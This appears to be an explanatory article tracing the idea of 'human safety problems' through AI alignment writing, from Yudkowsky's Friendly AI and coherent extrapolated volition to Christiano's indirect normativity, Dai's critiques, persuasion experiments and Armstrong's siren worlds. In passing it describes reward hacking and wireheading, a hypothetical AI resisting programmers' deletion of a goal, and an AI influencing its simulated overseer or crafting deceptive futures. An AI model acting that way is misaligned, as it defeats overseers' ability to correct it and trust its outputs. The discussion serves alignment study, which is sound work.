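# Human safety problems: how AI alignment writers came to describe people as having AI-like failures, and how the idea was received

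## What a human safety problem is

A human safety problem is a counterpart, in people, of a known safety problem in artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety researchers have catalogued ways a machine can do well in training but fail afterwards. It may face conditions unlike those it learned from, someone may find an input that fools it, or it may collect its reward without doing the job. Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on a person to set the goal, rate the machine's work and correct its errors. If people fail in similar ways, a machine that does exactly what its user wants could still do harm, because the user's goals or beliefs are wrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the idea under this name in December 2018. He uses "human-AI safety" for the safety of people and AI as one system.

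### Machine failures and their proposed human versions

| Problem | Machine case | Proposed human case (not a finding) |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | A cleaning robot that learned its work in a factory behaves dangerously in an office | Someone has to judge a situation unlike any that shaped their moral sense |
| Adversarial example | Tiny changes to a photograph make an image classifier mislabel it | An argument convinces nearly everyone who reads it, and is wrong |
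| Reward hacking | A robot that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt covers the camera | A drug produces pleasure without the things that pleasure normally accompanies |

Distributional shift is a change between the situations a system learned from and those it later meets. Training determines what a system does on the training examples and similar cases. In less similar cases, its behaviour is whatever the learned patterns happen to produce. The office robot example comes from Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a short wiki entry on the term. No test inside the factory would have exposed the robot's fault. The entry also describes a speech model that learned from clean recordings and performs badly on noisy ones. For people, it proposes any situation that past experience has not prepared them for or, on a larger scale, the whole modern world, compared with the environment in which humans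 evolved.

An adversarial example is an input that someone chooses or searches for because it makes a system give a badly wrong answer. To find one for an image classifier, someone can alter some of a photograph's pixels, keep the change if it moves the classifier towards the wrong label, and repeat. To a person, the photograph still looks the same. Such inputs almost never occur by chance, so a classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post about these inputs on the discussion forum LessWrong, says newer designs still have this weakness but expects their mistakes to look less strange to people.

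Reward hacking can happen without an outside attacker, when a designer who cannot measure the real goal rewards a stand-in for it and the system finds a way to increase the stand-in without advancing the goal. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list sources of misalignment in systems that learn from reward, including badly specified rewards, distributional shift, and wireheading, in which a system gains control of its own reward signal. Issawiki's entry pairs reward hacking with drug addiction and with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

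The human column needs some caution. Drug addiction is real, but nobody has established that it is the same sort of failure as the robot's, so that knowledge about one carries over to the other. This dispute has its own literature. The Issawiki entry calls its list of counterparts speculative and "probably a dumb idea". Dai himself has asked for research that would supply "some empirical evidence as to how much of a problem it really is".

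### Three claims that often run together

The weakest claim is that people make mistakes, including mistakes about what is good for them and what is right. Everyone in this debate accepts it, and some designs for safe AI start from it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a new training method because people's ratings are no use when a task is too complicated for them to evaluate. Paul Christiano, its first author and then a researcher at OpenAI, had earlier listed what he would like an AI to help him with in *Corrigibility* (2017). The list includes making better decisions and clarifying his own preferences, which is help that a person with faultless judgement would not want.

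Dai's stronger claim is that people judge well only in a small range of the situations they could face, and badly outside it, and that the edges of this range are hard to draw. Everyday situations fall within the range, so a good everyday record can't settle whether Dai is right or whether, as is usually assumed, people judge well in general and only occasionally fail on odd inputs. Sceptics answer that slow, explicit reasoning has already worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, so the range may be much larger than gut reactions would suggest. Dai concedes some of this but thinks explicit reasoning has its own adversarial examples, in the form of arguments.

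Even a small region would do little harm if people stayed inside it. The case for worry therefore also depends on the claim that an AI may push people out of it even while serving them well. It can give them power faster than they learn to use it, or invent pleasures that part of their motivation cannot resist. While trying to find out what they like best, it can also in effect search for inputs that fool them. Writers disagree about whether an AI that is trying to help would notice the edge of the region and hold back, and about how much damage could happen before AI systems were good enough to do so.

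A critic could accept Dai's claim that human judgment is reliable only in a small region of situations but doubt that AI will push people out of it. They might, for instance, expect a helpful AI to slow people down and steady their thinking. A critic could also disagree with Dai by expecting a great deal of upheaval but trusting people to reason their way through it. Replying that people of course make mistakes doesn't address either of Dai's claims, and neither does defending his view only by listing human errors.

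### The terms of the debate

In economics, a **principal** is someone who has another person, the agent, act on their behalf. Writers on AI use the word for the person or group whose wishes an AI should serve, which might be a single user, a company or, in some proposals, all of humanity.

**Intent alignment** is Christiano's narrow sense of alignment, which depends on the AI's motive. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who buys apples for H, believing that H likes them, is aligned even if H prefers oranges. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

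A **corrigible** AI accepts correction and helps its overseers stay in charge. Some writers use the term to mean little more than an AI that lets people switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses it more broadly to include keeping people informed, helping them find and fix their mistakes in building the AI, and leaving them in effective control of their resources. He thinks such an AI would tend to improve, because even with a rough idea of its overseer's preferences, it could predict that the overseer would want it to understand them more accurately.

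Christiano's iterated amplification (IDA) starts with a human who answers questions with help from an AI model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version, which trains the model to imitate the human and model working together, gives the improved model back to the human, and repeats. This lets the system solve hard problems using answers to easier ones. The human's judgement affects training in every round that uses a real person, but the first experiments did not test this because OpenAI replaced the human with an algorithm to avoid the complications of using people.

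### A convincing argument that is wrong

Suppose a woman drawing up her will asks a well-meaning AI for the most convincing moral argument it can find about who should inherit. The AI drafts ten thousand arguments, estimates how strongly each would persuade her, and gives her the one it ranks highest, which concludes that she owes nothing to a brother who depends on her. The argument is wrong because the word "owe" changes meaning halfway through. Like most readers, she does not notice the change, so she thanks the AI and rewrites her will.

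Her good record with her friends' arguments is genuine, but it gives her almost no protection against a search through thousands of candidates. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a wrong argument that she would find more convincing than any sound one. If she heard a dozen arguments from friends, the chance of meeting at least one of these would be 1 − 0.999<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.2 per cent. Among ten thousand drafts, the chance is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, which is above 99.99 per cent, and a procedure that picks the most convincing draft will then pick one of them. The rate of one in a thousand is invented, and the example would fail if no wrong argument could ever beat the best sound one. But at any rate above zero, a long enough search will almost certainly find such an argument.

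Researchers have already built a small version of this selection step. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about political issues. They trained a second model on some 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. In some of the conversations, the chatbot generated at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 percentage points to the average shift in opinion on openly available models, and for one small model the shift rose from roughly 6 points to 9. On the leading commercial models it added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

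Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, and under it one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than ten under other prompts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports from the same experiments that 62 per cent of that version's claims were accurate under this prompt, against 78 per cent under the rest. The will remains a thought experiment, because the models were told to argue an assigned side on politics, not private morals, and an inaccurate claim can support a true conclusion. But the study does show that methods which make an argument more persuasive can also make it less accurate. The persuasion also partly lasted, with between 36 and 42 per cent of the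 shift that GPT-4o had produced remaining a month later.

Experience with human persuaders may also prepare people poorly for AI ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, who included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for different groups of human persuaders.

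The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell to zero. This suggests that a slower exchange would help the woman with the will, but only somewhat, because the slowed AI still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did.

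This AI is aligned by the definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, because the user wanted a convincing argument and it tried to find her one. A thoughtful assistant would realise that she wanted one in order to reach a true conclusion, and it would try to throw out the fallacies. To succeed, though, it must be able to tell a sound moral argument from one that merely seems sound, and wanting that ability doesn't provide it. Christiano says explicitly that an aligned AI can make moral and psychological errors, and his definition excludes fixing them except where that is part of getting the AI to try to do what its user wants. If the AI learned what a good argument looks like from people's ratings, it will also tend to keep the arguments that fool people, because people rated those highly.

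A corrigible AI would not obviously catch the mistake either. Christiano expects such an AI to foresee that its overseer would object to a manipulative plan, and this seems right for an AI that is deliberately misleading someone. The AI in the example has no such plan. It believes the argument, or at least has no reason to doubt it, and she believes it too. If it checks with her afterwards, the argument has already altered her judgement, and she answers that she is delighted. Checking beforehand works better. She might ask for the strongest counterarguments, or a week's delay before signing anything, and a cautious AI could offer both whenever the stakes were high. But she would still have to weigh the counterarguments herself, and a search for the most convincing ones can go wrong in the same way.

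If she were the human in an iterated amplification scheme, the mistake would also affect more than her will. The next model would learn to imitate the answer she gave after reading the argument, and she would consult that model on later questions.

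## 2001 to 2008: programmers' values in Friendly AI and extrapolated volition

Some of the earliest writing on AI safety dealt with the failings of the small group of programmers who might build the first machine more intelligent than a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on this problem at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected such a machine to improve itself quickly and become too powerful for anyone to restrain, so a mistake in its goals could be permanent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term Friendly AI for systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, and asked how people with ordinary human faults could build them.

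### Selfishness as an evolved trait

Yudkowsky thought that many people were generalising from humans when they assumed that any intelligent being would look after itself first. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so the goals it produces centre on the individual who has them. A mind that programmers design has no such history and would put itself first only if someone built it that way or something went wrong.

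He gave a similar account of self-serving beliefs, in which four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. One admits he wants the perks. Another says she wants to serve the tribe and would do about as well as anyone. A third also wants to serve the tribe, but sincerely and wrongly believes he would do far better than the rest. The last wants the perks and lies about her ability. The third wins the most support, because people are good at spotting lies and he can make grand promises without lying. Over many generations, selection therefore favours people who seek power and honestly believe they seek it for everyone's good.

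Yudkowsky argued that an AI without this history is about as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in its own favour. He accepted that some malfunctions, such as wireheading, are more likely to affect the AI's own workings. But he didn't expect human selfishness to appear by accident, even in an AI built with simulated evolution, unless the programmers also reproduced the pressures that had shaped people.

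This argument suits an AI that programmers write and teach by hand. It is weaker for today's language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up human biases by imitation. It also doesn't address the programmers' own errors, even though they would be teaching the AI what Friendliness means. By Yudkowsky's account, they could be sincere about their motives and still be wrong.

### Keeping programmers' mistakes out of the goals

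Yudkowsky's answer was a design that would let the AI correct its makers' errors, including errors about which goals the AI should have. He called each of the design's three parts a "semantics", meaning a way for the AI to interpret its own goals. A supergoal is something the AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it pursues as a means to another goal.

Suppose an AI has three supergoals and is certain of all of them. A programmer realises that the third was a mistake and tries to delete it. The AI predicts that if it allows the change, its future self will pursue only two of its three goals. That future is worse by its present standards, so it resists.

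External reference semantics makes the AI uncertain about its goals. The AI treats them as hypotheses about something outside itself, which the programmers know more about than it does, and treats what they type as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 cases, the programmer correctly approves a Friendly action in 72,000 and mistakenly approves an unFriendly one in 100. If the programmer approves, the probability that the action is Friendly therefore rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If the programmer says nothing, it still rises to about 95 per cent, because programmers object to bad actions more often than they praise good ones.

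The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to accept correction. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. An AI that stopped the programmers from correcting it would lose its best way of learning where the description is wrong.

But the AI's trust in the programmers comes from the programmers themselves, and untrustworthy programmers would also say they were reliable. Yudkowsky accepted that this limits what they can teach the AI. If the AI studies human nature and estimates a 0.2 per cent chance that self-serving beliefs have led the programmers to overstate everything, it will never be more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything on their word alone. A deliberate lie would do more harm than an honest mistake, because programmers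 who lie about one thing may also have lied about how to detect lies.

**Shaper/anchor semantics** gives the AI the reasoning behind the programmers' moral judgements. A shaper is anything that produces or changes a moral view, such as a belief in equality, or the deeper habit of demanding a reason before treating two people differently. If the AI finds that a programmer called an action right because of a sound principle and a false factual belief, it keeps the principle, corrects the belief and works out what she should have said. An anchor is a judgement whose reasons the AI does not fully know, such as a programmer's firm view that something is wrong when she can't fully explain why. The AI assumes that a good reason may exist and looks for it, so the prohibition can survive even if the one argument she offered is bad.

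Yudkowsky expected this to make the choice of programmer matter less. People who are repeatedly asked why they believe something tend to fall back on reasons they think any listener would accept. Two AIs that learned such reasons from two different people should therefore agree with each other more than those people do. He knew that many of the reasons would be rationalisations, which people invent after reaching a conclusion. He thought this did little harm if the AI took the reasons seriously and dropped the conclusion, because a hypocrite's stated principles can be better than his conduct.

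This works if the reasons people share are good ones. A mistake that nearly everyone makes, like the one in the argument about the will, could pass for part of human morality. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check its shallower principles against its deeper ones, but he thought philosophy was so difficult that a young AI's conclusions about it might be useless.

**Causal validity semantics** covers mistakes in the design itself, including the possibility that shapers are the wrong idea. Yudkowsky compared it to someone typing "friendly" who accidentally hits a q and deletes it because it was never part of the plan. The AI should treat a programming bug or a confused theory of Friendliness the same way and rewrite itself as its makers would have written it without the error. A later message about the design on the SL4 mailing list, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, summarized the aim as "Be the AI that the best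 possible programmer would have built."

The principle behind this is that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. It is also meant to restrain an AI that loses all faith in people. If human morality is worthless, so is the purpose humans gave the AI, and the AI has no better one of its own. Yudkowsky saw that the principle has no natural stopping point, because every chain of causes goes back to before people or values existed. His fallback was a system in which each part is judged by the whole set of principles, and he admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this point.

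### What humanity would want

*Creating Friendly AI* was mostly about how an AI should correct its goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what those goals should be. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his **volition**, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

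Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone alive. An AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed, estimate what they would want after certain improvements, and act where the estimates agree. The table covers each clause of the definition.

| Clause | What the AI works out | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | What people would want if they had the facts | Fred would ask for box B |
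| "thought faster" | What they would want after longer or cleverer thought | After another week, someone drops an elaborate plan for reaching a banana and finds a simple one |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | What they would want without the motives they reject in themselves | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing |
| "had grown up farther together" | How they would develop in one another's company | The model should not be of someone who makes decisions alone in a padded cell |
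| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Which results it can predict | Where the future depends on choices people haven't made, the AI leaves the options open |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Where wishes support each other, counting their strength | A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which desires people would want it to count | The AI asks whether Fred wants a given desire included |
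| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want a different procedure | The process can rewrite or replace itself |

Yudkowsky used three measures for how far to trust the result. **Spread** is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are. **Muddle** is how far those wishes conflict, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If the distance is short, the person would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. If it is medium, they would need a long education first, and if it is long, they would find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

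If spread and muddle were too great, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely instead of guessing. He also wanted distant wishes to have more power to prevent things than to cause them. For example, if people's far-off future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, that might justify protecting existing cheesecakes but not urging people to fill their lives with them. He called the three measures ad hoc, and changed his mind about some of the rules for using them before he finished the essay.

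CEV was a starting point. Under it, the AI's first task would be to find out what process people would want in place of CEV, which might be a constitution or no AI at all. The AI would have to be very reliable even for this first task. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to someone extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

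### Why the programmers should not decide

Yudkowsky rejected the simpler approach of writing down some good moral principles and building an AI to follow them, partly because human motivation includes hundreds of drives and any short list would leave most of them out. An AI that followed ten principles perfectly could still sacrifice everything else people care about, for example by keeping them safe at the cost of their liberty.

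The programmers would also lock in the morality of their own time. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and Yudkowsky thought that some practice considered respectable today might look just as bad to later generations. He said that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into the AI, he would get at least three wrong. The programmers had no special claim to decide for everyone else, and letting them do so would give other people a reason to fight for control of the project.

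Yudkowsky tested this reasoning on people whose values he hated. He imagined members of al-Qaeda who were competent enough to build a Friendly AI and cautious enough to fear they were mistaken. Neither he nor they would want the other side to build in its present beliefs. But each side could accept advice from the other to distrust its present self, extrapolate further and include everyone, so he followed that advice himself.

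The thought experiment assumes that both sides already doubt themselves, which most fanatics do not. It also leaves the programmers with a good deal of power, because they would still choose the method of extrapolation, and different reasonable methods might lead to different futures. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", but thought it much less of an imposition than a list of commandments.

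### The last judge

Extrapolation might also reveal that most people are not very nice. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 per cent of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation, and the other 80 per cent vote to exclude that minority or to permit the torture of newly created minds. CEV does not rule this out, and he declined to add a rule against it because a programmer who corrects the result whenever he dislikes it is again imposing his own values.

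Yudkowsky suggested that a tolerant, broad-minded human, the **Last Judge**, might look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. The judge could approve or veto the outcome but not adjust it. After a veto, the programmers could try another reasonable starting point, though Yudkowsky thought they should have only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log<sub>2</sub> 3, or roughly 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and choosing among many more would amount to picking the future they liked.

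The Last Judge would have the extremely hard task of telling a real disaster from moral progress that looked like one, because Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. A person from America in 1800 who saw the year 2000, for example, might approve of the end of slavery but recoil from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky doubted that he could judge reliably himself. In the terms of the later debate, the judge would face distributional shift, because nothing in a person's life prepares them to assess a civilisation made by a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had not decided whether the final design would need a judge, and said that setting one up safely would be difficult.

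### Corrupted hardware

In October 2008 Yudkowsky returned to human motives in a series of blog posts, this time treating them as a problem for anyone trying to act well. *Why Does Power Corrupt?* extends his story about the tribal chief. A young revolutionary sincerely believes that the old leaders are corrupt and that he would rule for everyone's benefit. Once he has power, he begins to use it for himself and his family. He never planned to do this, but he inherited the tendency from ancestors who left more descendants because of it.

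*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* argued that someone who judges actions entirely by their results will get better results from a firm rule against seizing power, even though the rule will occasionally stop him from doing good. Evolution gave people a tendency to believe that their own rise would help their group, so the belief is poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky described this condition by saying that people run on "corrupted hardware". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that taking power would help on one occasion in a hundred, but would seem to help on that occasion and on twenty of the others. Whenever it seemed right, he would have only a 1 in 21 chance of being correct.

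Yudkowsky applied this to the philosopher's question of whether to kill one innocent person to save five, when the killing is certain to work and there is no other way to save them. He replied that a human can never be sure enough that these conditions hold to act on them, although an AI without the human tendency to corruption might be. In *Ethical Injunctions*, he defended rules that a person keeps even after finding a persuasive reason to break them.

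The ethical injunction was first a safety measure for machines. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that concludes its programmers were wrong about nearly everything. In his view, unless the AI is already far more intelligent than they are, it should treat this conclusion as a sign that something in it has broken. In his 2008 posts, he asked people to treat some of their own conclusions with the same suspicion. He had also become more pessimistic since his earlier work, when he thought that someone who valued altruism and studied evolutionary psychology could "pretty much win completely" against rationalisation.

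Such rules protect best against familiar temptations, because people have often seen what happens when others lie, kill or seize power for a good cause. They help less when someone meets an entirely new moral argument or must decide how to use an unprecedented technology, because no one has had time to learn which rules to keep.

### Extrapolated people and living people

Yudkowsky had therefore already described people as unfit to direct a powerful AI without help. Most of the flaws he named appear in ordinary life, such as ignorance, selfishness, hatred, self-deception and the prejudices of their era. Dai later made a different claim, that human judgement breaks down outside a small range of situations. Yudkowsky came close to it when he wrote, "I do not know the search space of arguments which move me." He also thought people might not want the AI to model every kind of social influence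 on them, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

Yudkowsky relied on extrapolation to remove these flaws. Living people would not need to be good judges, because the AI would consult modelled people who had more knowledge and more time. Dai's hybrid proposal of 2018 uses idealised humans for a similar purpose. But extrapolation takes people's judgement very far from the conditions that formed it. Yudkowsky suggested imagining someone who receives new knowledge, sits and thinks for a year and then grows for another fifty. The process should correct people's errors if they reason well under those conditions, but it may add new ones if they don't, and the safeguards might not reveal them. Spread would show when modelled people reached many different conclusions, but not when they all found the same bad argument convincing.

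Yudkowsky did see that a machine could harm people by obeying them. He imagined giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it if he insists, and saw little moral difference between doing that and killing Fred. He had also considered machines that change what people want. In a dialogue from *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI told to satisfy its programmer offers to rewire his brain so that everything satisfies him. Yudkowsky treated this as a fault in the AI's goals, to be fixed by making those goals depend on what the programmer had meant before any change to his brain.

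He came closest to Dai's worry when answering a question about people who disagree with the CEV. He guessed that an AI that argued with humanity, or even showed people its reasoning, "would hurt us", because people need to work out their own philosophies and might come to rely on asking the machine. But he took this as a reason for a CEV to keep quiet while it helped, and did not ask what would happen to people's values in a world full of well-meaning AIs that answered every question.

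## 2009 to spring 2018: can the human in the design be trusted?

Yudkowsky never turned CEV into a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow. Some later designs were simpler because the AI would adopt the conclusions of one person or a small group, real or simulated, instead of humanity's. These designs depended heavily on whether those people were suited to that role.

CEV and many of these designs are examples of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls **indirect normativity**. The wiki entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, so that nobody has to write the values down.

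### One person and an unlimited computer

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gave the first precise version. He did not think it was an adequate solution, but he knew of no earlier exact description of a goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible results.

The construction starts with a record of one person's brain or behaviour. H is a mathematical model that fits this record, so it should respond to anything as the person would. T is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. H can use T for as long as it likes to study ethics, run copies of itself, simulate other people or design better minds to take over the job. Eventually H outputs a number, and the real AI's goal, U, is to make that number as high as possible. H can make the number depend on what the AI does, for instance by writing a program that works out what sort of world the AI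 has created and scores it.

The AI does not have to run any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup>, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. An AI can still have sensible beliefs about what H would decide. People can guess that H would disapprove of torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people do could guess it too and would avoid torture from the start.

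Christiano announced the idea to LessWrong readers in *Formalizing value extrapolation* as a way to save time. He thought that a catastrophe might be close and that philosophy is slow, so he wanted to leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule", meaning H. He added that nobody should want to run an AI with these values yet. The exact definition was useful because it let people make precise objections.

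Many of the objections were about H. One reader asked Christiano to suppose that someone had kidnapped him and shut him in a box for life to answer a moral question. After ten years, the reader thought, Christiano might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H would have an unlimited computer and would probably begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and some company. But with that freedom, H might simulate an attractive companion, move on to stronger pleasures and put off the question forever. Its early choices about its surroundings might also change its character, and so all its later choices. Another commenter thought that H would have to create and organise a whole community and stop everyone's values, including its own, from drifting, and that this was far too hard for one person.

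Christiano conceded that H's values might change in other ways. Someone who found himself at an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that he existed only in a hypothetical situation, and Christiano expected this discovery to change his own views about how much people in hypotheticals matter. Another commenter pointed out that if human values are largely selfish, H might decide that the AI should serve H and the other simulated people rather than the biological humans who built it.

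In these objections, an ordinary person goes wrong in conditions that no ordinary person has ever faced. Dai would later make a similar claim about everyone. The objections are guesses, and it is hard to see how anyone could test them. Christiano later said it was a fairly minor concern that his definition depended on hypothetical people so unlike real ones. He worried more that an AI might be able to gain power before it could reason about anything as abstract as U.

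A commenter had made that second point in 2012 with an example from cryptography. Suppose the designers replace the brain record with a hash of it, a string that is easy to compute from the record but practically impossible to reverse. T has unlimited power, so it can recover the record by trying every possibility, and U is the same goal as before. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that U probably forbids torture, but an AI that has only the formal definition cannot, so it is unsafe to assume that the AI can follow any reasoning about U that people can. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another or ask them, but the commenter doubted that it could frame the question when nobody knows how to define torture formally.

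Readers also discussed whether the AI could corrupt H. If H thinks about the AI while the AI is thinking about H, the AI may be able to influence H to choose a number that is easy to increase. One commenter suggested that H receive no input from the AI at all. This would isolate H for protection, whereas the usual proposal is to seal the dangerous AI in a box.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a response from the same period, objected that the design leaves all the hard work to simulated people. It proposed that researchers identify the decision procedure in the human brain, idealise it by its own standards and give the result to an AI. No simulated person would then have to stay sane for centuries. But living researchers would have to decide what counts as a correct idealisation, so the outcome would depend on their judgement instead of H's.

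According to a comment on *Human minds are fragile*, Bostrom called the boxed human a "crypt", and other ways of modelling a person had mostly replaced this one.

### Philosophers as a black box

Dai objected to Christiano's design for a different reason. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai (2013) argued that an AI that will control the long-term future needs answers from nearly every branch of philosophy. It needs moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are worth creating, and the philosophy of mind and consciousness because the moral answers seem to depend on questions about the mind. Without decision theory and epistemology (the study of knowledge), it could keep making the same mistakes forever.

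The builders could try to solve all these problems themselves and program in the answers, an approach Dai called normative AI. Philosophers have made only slow progress on some of these problems over centuries, and the builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem that might come up before the end of the universe.

The alternative is to build something that can do philosophy as problems arise. This raises questions of **metaphilosophy**, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. A **black-box metaphilosophical AI** uses the minds of human philosophers to find answers, without its builders understanding how philosophers reason. Christiano's H is an example. The builders of a **white-box metaphilosophical AI** would have to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm.

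Dai objected that nobody could properly test Christiano's black-box design. The AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could work out what H would conclude. A weak version might answer so poorly that the builders would learn nothing about how a strong version would behave, while a bug might let a strong version get out of control. Even without bugs, it was unclear what would stop the AI from causing a disaster before it had solved its philosophical problems. With a white-box design, the builders could increase the AI's power slowly, check that its philosophy improved and correct errors as they appeared.

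One commenter thought that builders could test the human part separately. They could wait for whole brain emulation (a working computer copy of a person's brain) and put a team of emulated researchers inside the box. The AI's goal would only need to refer to a given program's output, and the builders could first check that the AI pursued such a goal correctly with simpler programs. Dai replied that brain-inspired AI or crude emulations would probably arrive before faithful copies of people, so a design that depended on faithful copies would come too late.

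Dai wasn't optimistic about the white-box approach either. There was no visible progress on metaphilosophy, though few people had tried to solve it, so there was no strong evidence that it was impossibly hard. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky's causal validity semantics was the closest existing work. Dai would have preferred to make people smarter first, perhaps through embryo selection, because that is ordinary science in which a mistake need not be fatal. He feared that research on Friendly AI would bring powerful AI closer and leave less time to make people smarter.

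In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was less convinced that people have to settle such questions in advance. He thought the case for studying decision theory was weaker than people often assume, and he still thought the subject might be left to an AI.

In 2013, Dai said that people could not check whether the box gave sane answers. He had not yet argued that the philosophers in the box would reason badly. His remedy was more intelligent people, which suggests that he expected philosophical skill to grow with general intelligence.

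### Futures that only look good

A person who only chooses between options can also choose badly if a machine has searched through enough of them. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considered proposals in which an AI's designers search through possible futures for one that people like. He asked readers to imagine a hostile AI that designs a future to fool them. This **siren world** is wonderful in every respect a person would think to check and dreadful in the others.

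Armstrong uses the hostile AI only to show that such futures are possible. A search for the most attractive future may then find one even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. He also described marketing worlds, which look so good because the search favours whatever looks good.

For example, suppose a judge scores a million possible futures by how good they look. Each score is the sum of the future's true value and a misleading appeal unrelated to that value. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero, but true value has a variance of 1 and misleading appeal has a variance of 9. The scores then have a variance of 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.16. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 15.4. True value accounts for a tenth of the variance in scores,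 so on average it contributes a tenth of the winning score, or about 1.5. Misleading appeal contributes the other 13.8 or so.

The judge greatly overrates the winner but still does better than picking at random, which has an expected value of zero. A longer search even helps a little, because the best-looking of only a hundred futures would have a true value of about 0.8.

The search does harm only if some further condition holds. For example, misleading appeal might do hidden damage because people in that future use resources on appearances that they need for their welfare. If each point of misleading appeal does more than a ninth of a point of damage, the winner is worse on average than a random future. With damage of a fifth of a point, the winner's net value is about −1.2. A longer search then makes the result worse, since the best-looking of only a hundred futures would have a net value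 of about −0.6. The search can also do harm if a very small number of futures are terrible but look better than any good one, as in Armstrong's siren worlds.

A later reader of Armstrong's post connected it to Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. Garrabrant would call the basic example above regressional, because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The failure is extremal if the measure stops tracking the goal at very high scores, and adversarial if someone games the measure on purpose, as the hostile AI does.

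Armstrong advised searching less and accepting a future that is good enough. In his view, acceptable futures are rare but siren and marketing worlds are much rarer, so a limited search will probably find an acceptable future before it finds a trap. A critic replied that lowering the standard for visible qualities does not improve hidden ones. Who is right depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose the judge takes the first future that scores above 5. If appeal carries a hidden penalty of a fifth of a point, the average result is about −0.5, which is better than −1.2 but still worse than choosing blindly. If the harm comes from a handful of traps, stopping at 5 will nearly always avoid them.

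The judge in this example assesses strange futures as reliably as ordinary ones, but the length of the search is enough to make the winner's score misleading. The score would be even more misleading if he also became less reliable as futures became stranger, because an extreme search tends to find strange futures.

### An AI that learns from someone who doesn't know what they want

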